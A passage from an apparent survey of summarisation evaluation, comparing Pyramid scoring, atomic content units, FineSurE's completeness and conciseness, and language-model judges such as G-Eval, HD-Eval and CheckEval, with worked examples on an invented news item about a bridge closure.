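These results are dated, because the newest models that wrote the summaries are from 2023 and newer checkers may well do better than GPT-4o. But current summaries still contain errors, since raters in the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues usually found the human-written ones more faithful. Model size also matters. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) reports a faithfulness score of 0.95 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.72 for one with half a billion.

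As blatant errors become rarer, more of the remaining cases depend on judgement. One GPT-4 summary in the long-document study said that a story explores themes of isolation, adaptation and the ethics of colonisation. Annotators marked this as an out-of-article error because the story never states its themes, but most of the checkers passed it. Many readers would call it a fair interpretation. FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute, but readers can disagree about a sentence like this one.

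## Relevance: coverage, importance and redundancy

A summary of the Harwick news item that reads only "The Mill Street bridge will close" is consistent and fluent, but its relevance is less clear. SummEval defines relevance as including all and only the important content. This summary contains nothing unimportant, but it omits the date, the cracks and the repairs.

"Only" requires high precision, the share of a summary's content that is important. "All" requires high recall, or coverage, the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. A very short summary can have perfect precision but low coverage, while a copy of the whole source has full coverage but low precision. SummEval's experts had to rate both with a single number, which may partly explain their low agreement on relevance.

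Redundancy is a separate problem, since a repeated fact can be important and still waste space. Fabbri and colleagues found that systems with more repeated word pairs tended to score lower on both relevance (system-level Kendall's tau of −0.46) and coherence (−0.38), so redundancy isn't specific to relevance.

Researchers measure coverage separately by listing the important content and then checking which items a summary contains. The methods differ mainly in who writes the list.

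### The Pyramid method

People choose different content when they summarise the same documents. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to make use of this variation. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe the procedure:

1. Several people each write a summary of the same material.
2. Annotators identify the pieces of information in these summaries, whatever the wording. Each piece is a content unit, which is at most a clause long.
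3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of writers who included it.
4. Annotators look for the units in a new summary and add up their weights. Content that no writer included has a weight of zero.
5. They divide the total by the highest total that a summary of a given size could reach.

In one set of six human summaries, all six writers reported that an executive named Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen. One wrote of his "hiring" and another of his "recruitment", but both count as the same unit, which has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so that unit has a weight of 3. The method's name comes from the typical shape of the results, with a few units at the top that every writer included and many at the bottom that only one did.

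Suppose that four people summarise the Harwick item:

| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge will close. | 4 |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports. | 4 |
| The closure is on 3 May. | 3 |
| Repairs should take eight months. | 2 |
| Repairs should cost £4 million. | 2 |
| Buses will use Station Road. | 1 |

The original score compares a summary with the best possible summary that has the same number of units, so it resembles precision. The modified score uses the best possible summary with as many units as the human summaries have on average, so it resembles recall. Here the weights add up to 16, so the four writers included four units each on average. The best possible summary of that size weighs 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13.

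| Summary | Weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge will close. | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 | 4 ÷ 13 = 0.31 |
| The Mill Street bridge, which has green railings, will close. Buses will use Station Road. | 5 | 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 | 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38 |
| The Mill Street bridge will close on 3 May because of cracks in two supports. Repairs should take eight months. | 13 | 13 ÷ 13 = 1.00 | 13 ÷ 13 = 1.00 |

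The two scores rank the first two summaries in opposite orders. The third would score just as well if it gave the cost of the repairs instead of their duration, so the method allows for different but equally good summaries. At DUC 2005, the modified score distinguished better between systems and agreed better with assessors' responsiveness scores. It also took less work, because annotators did not have to divide up content that was missing from the pyramid.

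Nenkova and colleagues also tested how many reference summaries the method needs. They collected ten summaries for each of three sets of articles and scored pairs of them against pyramids of different sizes. With only one reference, a summary's score could range from about 0.3 to almost 0.8 depending on who wrote the reference. The table shows how often a smaller pyramid led to a different conclusion from one with nine references. In a reversal, the less informative summary scored clearly higher.

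| References | Any different conclusion | Reversals, among pairs that really differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

They recommend four or five references. Many summarisation datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have only one.

### Atomic content units and RoSE

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the Pyramid method so that they could apply it to thousands of summaries. They used one reference per source and weighted every unit equally. Their atomic content units (ACUs) are single facts from the reference, each with just enough context to make sense alone. The researchers wrote all the units themselves, one for the main statement of each reference sentence and more for its other facts. Crowd workers who had passed a test then marked which units each system's summary contained.

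ACU score = units found in the summary ÷ all units from the reference

The resulting benchmark, RoSE, has about 22,000 scored summaries by 28 systems. They cover news from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chat conversations from SamSum. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. But the 0.75 covers only the matching of units to summaries, not whether another person would have written the same units. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues admit that writing the units remains somewhat subjective, but argue that this shouldn't favour any system because all of them are scored against the same list.

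The ACU score measures only recall, so a longer summary has more chances to match a unit. A normalised version reduces the score of any summary that is longer than the reference:

normalised score = ACU score × e^((1 − summary length ÷ reference length) ÷ α)

Here α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it so that scores no longer correlated with length. With an α of 2, for example, a summary twice as long as its reference would keep 61% of its score. Two systems, GSum and GLOBAL, had ACU scores of 44.5 and 36.4 out of 100, but GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and GLOBAL's 56. After normalisation, the scores were 34.9 and 34.1. ROUGE-1 also scored the two systems almost equally, at 45.5 and 45.2, but it didn't show that GSum covered more and GLOBAL was shorter.

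The penalty depends only on length, so it applies equally to useful extra content, padding and repetition. A summary can also repeat itself without penalty if it is no longer than the reference.

Matching the units by hand is slow, so *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) used RoSE to train automatic replacements. One version extracts units from the reference and checks each with an entailment model, while a faster version predicts the score directly.

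### Raters' preferences and summary length

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also asked workers from the same pool to give summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles an overall score from 1 to 5, without a list of units. In one condition, the workers read the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information. In another, they rated how much they liked the summary without seeing the article.

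Across 12 systems, ratings made with and without the article had a Pearson correlation of 0.93. They should have differed considerably, because nobody can judge coverage without knowing what the article says. Ratings made with the article correlated at 0.88 with average summary length, but at only −0.09 with the normalised ACU score. Agreement between workers who had read the article was low, with an alpha of 0.22. In a small follow-up with four workers, each worker's coverage ratings were easier to predict from their own ratings without the article (0.40) than from the other workers' coverage ratings (0.19).

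So these workers seem to have rated how much they liked a text, even when asked about coverage. Length apparently influenced SummEval's experts less, since its system-level tau with their relevance scores was only 0.16. This comparison is rough because the systems and the correlation coefficient were different.

A second set of ratings included summaries by two language models, GPT-3 and T0, that had not been fine-tuned (trained further) on the dataset. It also included summaries by versions of BART and BRIO that had been fine-tuned on the dataset's reference summaries.

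| Summary | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | ACU score | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 had the highest ratings and the lowest ACU score. Length can't explain why it was rated above BART, because their summaries were equally long on average. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect that workers liked GPT-3's general style, and warn that models trained on human preferences may exploit such tastes.

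But the ACU scores may be unfair to GPT-3, because BART and BRIO had learned from fine-tuning which facts CNN/DailyMail's editors tend to put in their bullet points. A summary with equally important but different facts would score low. The workers also rated the references below every system, which fits the low scores that SummEval's experts gave to references from the same dataset. The results show that raters' preferences and overlap with a reference are different things, but they don't show that the references' content was better chosen.

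### Completeness and conciseness in FineSurE

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, consider SummEval's definition of relevance too vague for people or models to apply reliably. FineSurE, whose consistency check Zhong and Litman tested on long documents, therefore replaces relevance with two scores:

1. Obtain a list of key facts. Each is a short sentence with one important piece of information and at most two or three entities. People write the list if possible, and otherwise a language model extracts it.
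2. Give a language model the list and the numbered sentences of the summary. For each key fact, the model decides whether the summary implies it and, if so, which sentences do.
3. Calculate the scores:

completeness = key facts that match at least one sentence ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that match at least one key fact ÷ all sentences

Completeness is a form of recall and conciseness a form of precision. Suppose that the list for the Harwick item has six key facts: (1) the bridge will close, (2) the date is 3 May, (3) two supports have cracks, (4) repairs should take eight months, (5) they should cost £4 million, and (6) buses will use Station Road. Here is a summary with four sentences:

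| Summary sentence | Key facts |
|---|---|
| Harwick council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 May. | 1, 2 |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports. | 3 |
| The bridge has green railings. | None |
| Repairs should take eight months. | 4 |

Four of the six key facts appear, so completeness is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Three of the four sentences contain a key fact, so conciseness is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Based on these matches, the summary should drop the railings and add the cost and the bus route.

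Small changes to the summary reveal some weaknesses in the formulas:

| Change | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first sentence | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| Repeat the sentence about the cracks in other words | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| Move the railings into the first sentence | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |
| Replace the summary with the whole news item | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |

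The conciseness score counts sentences and ignores their length, so unimportant details don't lower the score if they share a sentence with a key fact. Even the full news item scores higher than the original summary on both measures. Repeating a sentence that matches a key fact raises the conciseness score, because the copy also counts as a match. Anyone who replaces relevance with these two scores therefore needs a separate check for repetition and a limit on length.

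Song and colleagues tested the scores on REALSumm, a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries by 25 systems. People had written the key facts for REALSumm and marked which ones each summary contained. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores for individual summaries. In G-Eval, GPT-4 rates a whole summary on a numerical scale.

| Method | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE with human key facts | 0.69 | 0.51 |
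| FineSurE with machine-written key facts | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The first row overstates FineSurE's advantage, because the human scores came from the same list of key facts that FineSurE received. The second row is a fairer comparison with the other methods. The test also put G-Eval at a disadvantage, because Song and colleagues compared its coherence score with completeness and its relevance score with conciseness. They report that FineSurE still clearly outperformed versions of G-Eval that had more suitable prompts and the key facts.

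Comparing the first two rows is more informative because they have the same language model and matching procedure and differ only in the list of key facts. The correlation for completeness fell by 0.12 from the first row to the second, so GPT-4 evidently chose somewhat different key facts from the human annotators.

### Who decides what is important?

Matching facts to sentences is fairly objective, but the choice of key facts depends on the reader. For a bus passenger asking how the closure of the Mill Street bridge will affect journeys, the key facts would be the closure, its date, the eight months of repairs and the new bus route. The four-sentence summary above, unchanged, would then score 0.75 (3 ÷ 4) for completeness and 0.50 (2 ÷ 4) for conciseness, because the cracks would no longer count as important.

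One option is to let people who have written summaries of the source decide what is important. Every system then faces the same standard, and the difference in agreement between ACU matching and overall ratings in RoSE suggests that a rater's taste has less influence. With several writers, the weights are based on evidence of what people consider important instead of one person's opinion. But this assumes that the writers summarize well and have the same purpose as the eventual reader. With a single writer, it is hard to tell an important fact from a personal choice, and CNN/DailyMail's references even include links to other stories.

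The other option is to state in the request what the summary should cover, as DUC 2005 did. One request was for an account of the espionage case between Volkswagen and General Motors, including the issues, the charges, the people involved, the role of governments and the outcome. A summary that left out the charges was clearly incomplete, whatever a reference writer had chosen to include. But the request also included "any other relevant factors", so writers still had to use their judgement.

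A standard can also depend on the type of document. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSumBench, a benchmark with different categories of key facts for each of six domains. For news, these include the main topic, the immediate impact and official statements, and for meetings they include opinions, decisions and proposals. GPT-4o proposed key facts in these categories, and three language models voted on which to keep. Two experts compared the lists with those of UniSumEval, which uses the same criteria for all domains, and preferred the domain-specific lists 75% of the time.

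This supports adapting the standard to the material, but not favouring requests over references. The researchers derived most of the categories from human-written reference summaries, so the references still determined what kinds of content counted. Min, Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that purposes vary within a domain. One reader of a medical paper may want to know about treatments and another about how a disease spreads.

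When a language model writes the key facts, its output determines which content counts as important. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, had GPT-4o extract key facts from passages of novels and then check that each was supported, objective and significant. Experts agreed with 99% of its approvals on support and objectivity and 90% on significance, which suggests that significance was the hardest of the three to judge.

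Some methods don't show which facts they treat as important. *DUALVIEW* (2026) prompts a model for the fraction of key facts that a summary covers, but provides no list of them. The model has to choose the key facts without showing them, so a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects missing content or an odd choice of key facts. A yes-or-no checklist has the same problem if it includes a question about whether the summary covers the main points but doesn't list those points. Lee and colleagues count the Pyramid method among the forerunners of their checklists, but that method uses a list that anyone can inspect.

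Requests and reference summaries work best together. The request sets the purpose, and summaries written for that purpose by several people show which facts they consider essential. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluations specify in advance what characteristics a summary should have. The drawback is that every new purpose needs its own set of reference summaries. A coverage score is also only as convincing as the list of essential facts it is based on, and no single list can be the correct one for a request as open as "summarise this".

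### Coverage and conciseness in recent models

MSumBench shows how far the two scores can diverge. Crowd workers matched key facts to summaries of 150 documents, in English and in Chinese translation. The table gives percentages for eight models, most from 2024.

| Model | Completeness, English | Conciseness, English | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55 | 82 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 80 | 50 |
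| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51 | 85 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 78 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 81 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 74 | 32 |
| BART | 25 | 78 | – |
| mT5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

A single relevance score would blur differences that separate scores for coverage and conciseness show. BART and GPT-4o are equally concise, but GPT-4o covers twice as many key facts. Llama's coverage drops by more than a third in Chinese, while its conciseness falls only from 81 to 75.

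A completeness score of 55% isn't necessarily a failure. Unlike the modified Pyramid score, the formula doesn't account for how many facts fit into a summary of reasonable length, so a long list of key facts makes a full score unrealistic. The workers' agreement on matching was high (alpha 0.79), but it may be inflated because they saw a language model's judgment of each match before making their own. In UniSumEval, where annotators had similar help checking consistency, 95% of the wrong labels agreed with the model's suggestion.

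*TracSum* (2025), a benchmark in which each summary of a medical text must cover one aspect, found that models generally did better on completeness than on conciseness. They tended to add material only loosely related to the aspect. A narrow request leaves fewer facts to cover and makes more of the source irrelevant, which probably explains much of the difference from MSumBench.

For long sources, coverage depends on the level of detail. Deng and colleagues gave models whole novels, averaging 101,000 tokens, and asked 814 questions, each about a particular passage. They sorted the key facts of each passage into central themes, supporting points and specific details. These are the ranges of recall for six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

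| Level | Questions about meaning | Questions about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Central theme | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Supporting points | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Specific details | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 |

Recall of details was up to 0.10 lower for passages in the middle of a book than for those near the beginning or end. The correlation between recall and answer length was close to zero at every level. Deng and colleagues conclude that models struggle with fine detail in long texts. They may be right, but the low recall may also partly reflect sensible selection, since a good answer to a question about a theme can leave out many details. GPT-4o wrote each question from an existing list of key facts, so a question need not call for every fact on its list.

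Newer models can cover more. On long documents with text and images, *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) reports an atomic-claim recall of 0.90 for GPT-5's summaries and 0.71 for the next best proprietary models. These figures aren't comparable with MSumBench's because the sources and fact lists differ. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) uses evaluation scores to influence what models write, with FineSurE's completeness and conciseness as separate targets.

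Human writers still seem to select content better than the leading models of spring 2026. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that crowd workers rated human summaries as more informative than the models' summaries, although the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. Language-model judges also rated the human summaries as more informative, but they rated several models' summaries as equally concise or slightly more so. The researchers suggest that the models' simpler sentences make their summaries seem concise even though the summaries compress the source less.

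The workers' ratings are the opposite of those in RoSE, where people liked longer summaries and put the human references last. The RoSE references are probably one reason for the difference, since they are joined bullet points from a news website and a weak example of human summarising. A preference for length can't explain the 2026 result, because the shorter summaries were rated higher. But the workers rated informativeness without a list of key facts, so their scores don't show which important facts the models left out.

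## Automatic judges that answer many small questions and combine the answers

Lists of key facts and atomic claims give a judge small questions to answer about relevance and consistency. Several methods extend this idea to all four dimensions by splitting each into sub-aspects, having a language model score each sub-aspect, and combining the scores. A judge that gives a single score per dimension is a useful baseline for measuring what the splitting adds.

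### One question or one rating per dimension

UniEval (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns each dimension into one yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary?" According to NotesByLex's *UniEval*, a note on a machine-learning blog, the score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". In practice, the formula leaves out any probability that the model gives to other words:

score = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

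If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. A yes or no answer would only sort summaries into two groups, but the score can be used to rank them.

G-Eval (2023) has the model rate a summary, usually from 1 to 5, and averages the possible ratings according to their probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

G-Eval's prompt contains the definition of the dimension and a list of evaluation steps that a language model generated from that definition. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the summary's score is the weighted average, 4.1. If the probabilities aren't available, researchers can have the model rate the summary 20 times and average the ratings.

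Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that G-Eval's published fluency prompt sets a scale from 1 to 3, although SummEval's raters used 1 to 5, and that its criteria differ greatly from theirs. This mismatch lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analysed a summary before rating it, probably because the model then followed the wrong criteria more closely. Chiang and Lee also recalculated G-Eval's correlations from the GPT-4 responses that its developers had released, and got quite different numbers from the published ones.

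They also found that simply having the model write an analysis first improves a single rating. The table gives ChatGPT's Pearson correlations with the experts on SummEval. The fluency figures come from a corrected prompt.

| Dimension | G-Eval's method (rating only) | Analysis, then rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.44 |

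The average rises from 0.39 to 0.52 without any splitting. A poor result from a single rating therefore doesn't prove that the dimension is too broad to judge as a whole, because the model may have had no room to reason.

A single question can also work well if the model has the right training. UniEval is a T5 model trained on synthetic labels, and it is much smaller than GPT-4. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it had an average Pearson correlation of 0.55 on SummEval, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4's ratings.

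### HD-Eval: generated sub-aspects and fitted weights

Liu and colleagues developed HD-Eval to improve on GPT-4's single ratings. It works as follows:

1. Ask a language model to list narrower sub-aspects of the four dimensions.
2. Have GPT-4 rate each summary from 1 to 5 on every sub-aspect. The prompt also names the dimension to which the sub-aspect belongs.
3. Train a small model to predict the experts' scores from these ratings.
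4. Find the sub-aspects that matter most to the small model, split those further, and repeat.

The last step is called pruning. The researchers measure a sub-aspect's importance by shuffling its ratings among the summaries and seeing how much worse the small model's predictions become. If the predictions hardly change, the sub-aspect stays in the model but is not divided further.

For SummEval, this process produced 12 sub-aspects and then nine more at the next level, which makes 25 ratings per summary when added to the four original dimensions. The small model is a neural network that predicts all four expert scores from all 25 ratings, so a summary's grammar rating can affect its coherence score.

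Combining many ratings gives a finer scale. Liu and colleagues compare scores for seven summaries of an article about the footballer Andros Townsend. GPT-4's single coherence ratings were all 2 or 3, which left 9 of the 21 pairs tied. HD-Eval's scores ranged from 2.10 to 3.89 with no ties, but the summary that the experts liked best came fourth.

### How much of the gain comes from splitting?

Liu and colleagues removed parts of HD-Eval one at a time. These are the average correlations with the experts over the four dimensions:

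| Version | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's single ratings | 0.538 | 0.513 |
| Four dimension ratings, fitted weights | 0.576 | 0.516 |
| Dimensions and sub-aspects, simple average | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| Dimensions and first 12 sub-aspects, fitted weights | 0.611 | 0.534 |
| Full HD-Eval (25 ratings, fitted weights) | 0.617 | 0.535 |

The full method raises the Pearson correlation by 0.079. Fitting weights to the four dimension ratings, without splitting the dimensions, raises it by 0.038, and adding the sub-aspects to the fitted model raises it by another 0.041. Splitting the dimensions and taking a simple average raises it by only 0.017. Splitting therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a half of the gain, depending on whether it is added before or after the fitted weights. The nine sub-aspects at the lowest level add just 0.006.

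The lower estimate may understate how well splitting works. Liu and colleagues describe the simple average as covering all the ratings. If that includes sub-aspects of the other dimensions, the coherence score was partly based on ratings for grammar and factuality.

For Spearman correlation, by contrast, splitting with a simple average accounts for 0.017 of the total gain of 0.022, and fitted weights add almost nothing. So fitting mostly improves the spacing of the scores and hardly changes the order of the summaries. This makes sense for SummEval, where consistency and fluency scores cluster at 5. A fitted model can learn to predict a score near 5 unless several ratings are poor, which raises Pearson's coefficient even if the ranking stays the same.

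The gains also differ between dimensions:

| Dimension | Pearson: GPT-4 | Pearson: HD-Eval | Spearman: GPT-4 | Spearman: HD-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Fluency | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Only coherence improves clearly on both measures. HD-Eval offers little help on the other three dimensions to someone choosing the better of two summaries.

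The comparison with GPT-4's single ratings also gives HD-Eval an advantage, because only HD-Eval learned from the experts' scores. Liu and colleagues trained it on half of SummEval and tested it on the other half, but they do not say whether they divided the data by article or by summary. SummEval has 16 system summaries of each article, so a random division by summary would put nearly every article in both halves. The small model receives only ratings, not text, so it can't identify an article directly, and any overlap probably had a small effect.

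A bigger limitation is that both halves have the same three experts and very likely the same 16 systems. The result of 0.617 shows that the weights work for more summaries of the same kind, but not that they would work for different raters or for newer models, whose summaries have different faults.

Results on other tasks suggest that splitting alone does not reliably help. With a simple average, splitting raised the Pearson correlation from 0.567 to 0.600 for chat responses but lowered it from 0.436 to 0.406 for sentences generated from structured data. The kind of fitted model also matters. On SummEval, a single decision tree reached only 0.505, worse than GPT-4's ratings without splitting.

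### When generated sub-aspects drift from the definition

A list of sub-aspects can look sensible and still measure something other than its parent dimension. Four of HD-Eval's 12 first-level sub-aspects for SummEval have this problem:

| Sub-aspect | What earns a high rating | How it departs from SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Information that the source implies but does not state | No dimension rewards such additions |
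| Entity consistency | The same names for people and places throughout the summary | Consistency means agreement with the source |
| Temporal consistency | The same tense throughout the summary | Consistency means agreement with the source |
| Engagingness | Interesting writing | Fluency covers faults in sentences, not interest |

Novelty is the strangest of these, since Liu and colleagues define it as "new information that is not explicitly stated in the original article" but that readers can infer. For the Harwick news item, a summary could add that bus passengers face longer journeys until the new year. This is a plausible guess, but the item doesn't say how long the new route takes, so one of SummEval's experts might well have marked the sentence as unsupported. The sound summary from earlier adds no new information, so it would get a low rating for novelty. If it got 5 for coverage,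 5 for avoiding redundancy and 1 for novelty, its simple average would be 3.7, although it has no fault under SummEval's definition of relevance.

The prompt helps explain the drift because it left out SummEval's definitions. It only named the four dimensions and described a summary in one sentence. Without the definitions, consistent names and tenses are a reasonable interpretation of "consistency".

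Fitted weights can reduce the damage, because the small model can give little or no weight to a rating that doesn't help predict the experts' scores. But they can also hide the problem. If engaging summaries tend to be fluent, for example, engagingness would get weight even though it isn't part of fluency. So a good correlation with human ratings doesn't show that the sub-aspects match the definition.

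### CheckEval: a checklist of yes-or-no questions

Lee and colleagues saw similar drift when they let a language model choose sub-aspects, including confusion between coherence and fluency. In CheckEval, people therefore choose the sub-aspects and write at least one seed question for each. A "yes" always counts in the summary's favour. GPT-4o then expands the list in two ways:

- **Diversification** adds questions from other angles. In one example, a question about spelling leads to one about sentence fragments.
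- **Elaboration** adds more specific questions. The same spelling question leads to one about the spelling of proper nouns.

GPT-4o also removes questions that duplicate others, fit a different dimension, or wouldn't indicate better quality if answered "yes". The diversification example shows why this is needed, because its new question about fragments is word for word the seed question for another sub-aspect.

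The table shows how the checklist for SummEval grew:

| Dimension | Seed questions | Added by diversification | Added by elaboration | Removed | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 23 |
| Consistency | 3 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| Fluency | 4 | 11 | 24 | 4 | 35 |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

A judge reads the source and the summary and answers the questions, several at a time. The score for a dimension is the share of "yes" answers:

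score = "yes" answers ÷ all questions

A summary that gets 15 "yes" answers to 20 questions scores 0.75. The individual answers show where it lost points, which a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't.

Most of the checklist's value seems to come from the 15 seed questions. Averaged over 12 judges, the Spearman correlation with SummEval's expert ratings was 0.48 with the full checklist and 0.46 without the expansion. Leaving out the filter made no visible difference.

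Questions chosen by people can also drift. Two of the five seed questions for relevance are about whether the summary uses the source's terminology and key phrases. A summary that replaces "supports" with "piers" could lose points for this, even though SummEval defines relevance by content, not wording. None of the five covers repetition, which SummEval's raters had to penalise under relevance.

A checklist can also be stricter about the definition than the raters were. One fluency question requires correct capitalisation throughout, so a judge that answers it correctly will mark down most SummEval summaries for missing capitals, which the experts seem to have ignored. Lee and colleagues found that CheckEval did worse than G-Eval on fluency among summaries that the experts rated below 3. They suspect the experts cared more about general readability than strict correctness.

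### CheckEval's results against single ratings

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval on 12 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo. These are the average Spearman correlations with SummEval's experts, calculated from their results for each model:

| Dimension | G-Eval | CheckEval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | +0.04 |
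| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.48 | +0.08 |

Half of the overall gain comes from fluency, where the comparison may be unfair. Lee and colleagues used G-Eval's published prompts unchanged, so they probably used the fluency prompt that Chiang and Lee had found to be defective. Without fluency, the average gain falls from 0.08 to just under 0.06.

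They also took only one rating from each model for G-Eval, so its scores were not averaged and were less fine-grained. Averaging three ratings instead hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on only one model and on chat responses rather than summaries.

The improvement was largest for models that did badly with single ratings. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.18 to 0.45 for Mistral-Small, which has 22 billion parameters, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. A checklist thus seems mainly to make poor judges usable. This has practical value because GPT-4o mini reached 0.49 with the checklist and cost $1.30 to check the 1,600 summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo cost about $66.

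### Do different judges give the same answers?

Two research groups can reach different conclusions about the same summaries if the result depends on which model does the judging. Lee and colleagues therefore measured agreement between judge models with Krippendorff's alpha. Across all 12 models, alpha was 0.48 for CheckEval and 0.09 for G-Eval. With CheckEval, the three large open models reached 0.67, but the three small ones reached only 0.24.

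One possible explanation is that two options are easier to agree on than five. To test this, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's ratings into "high" and "low", but this raised alpha only to 0.11. The number of options therefore explains little of the difference.

The comparison is also weak because CheckEval's alpha appears to measure agreement on individual answers, while G-Eval's measures agreement on whole ratings. Some checklist questions probably get a "yes" for almost every summary, and others for only a few. Judges that follow this pattern will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they can't tell a good summary from a bad one. Pooling SummEval's four dimensions makes the experts' agreement look higher for the same reason. Comparing the judges' final scores for each summary would be a better test.

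The results for each dimension also show that models can agree with one another without being accurate. With CheckEval, the 12 models agreed most on relevance (0.76) and least on consistency (0.30), while SummEval's experts agreed most on consistency and least on relevance. Relevance is also the one dimension where CheckEval didn't improve correlation with the experts, so the models may share a view of relevance that differs from the experts'.

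### People who use the checklist

A judge can disagree with the experts because it answers the questions badly or because the questions don't capture what the experts rated. To separate these two causes, Lee and colleagues had three people with PhD-level training in computer science answer the checklist questions for 20 SummEval summaries, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. Each person gave about 2,000 answers.

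| Comparison | Spearman |
|---|---|
| People with the checklist and the original expert ratings | 0.69 |
| People with the checklist and Mistral-Large with the checklist | 0.73 |
| People with the checklist and Qwen2.5-72B with the checklist | 0.72 |
| People with the checklist and Llama 3.1 70B with the checklist | 0.73 |

The models matched the people who used the same checklist about as well as those people matched the original ratings. This suggests that part of the gap between CheckEval and the experts comes from the checklist itself, so a better model wouldn't close that part. Disagreements within the original ratings also limit how high any such correlation can go.

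These figures are rough. With 20 items, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.36 to 0.87. The wide range of quality also makes high correlations more likely, so the 0.69 isn't directly comparable with CheckEval's 0.48 on the full dataset.

The three people also answered the questions for 100 summaries, but only for relevance. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, or 0.49 with the three large models included. People and models can therefore disagree considerably even on narrow questions.

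### How to combine the answers

The share of "yes" answers gives each question the same weight. This seems neutral, but it means that the number of questions about a fault determines how much the fault matters. Here is an invented checklist for fluency with two faulty summaries:

- Summary A: "harwick council will close the bridge on 3 May."
- Summary B: "Harwick council will close the bridge because of."

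| Question | Sub-aspect | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every sentence start with a capital letter? | Formatting | No | Yes |
| Do all proper nouns have capital letters? | Formatting | No | Yes |
| Is every word spelled correctly? | Spelling | Yes | Yes |
| Is every sentence complete? | Completeness | Yes | No |

A has one wrong letter, but it fails two questions. B breaks off before giving the reason for the closure and fails only one. The ranking depends on the aggregation rule:

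| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Average within each sub-aspect, then across the three | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| The question on completeness counts three times | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| Pass only if every answer is "yes" | 0 | 0 |

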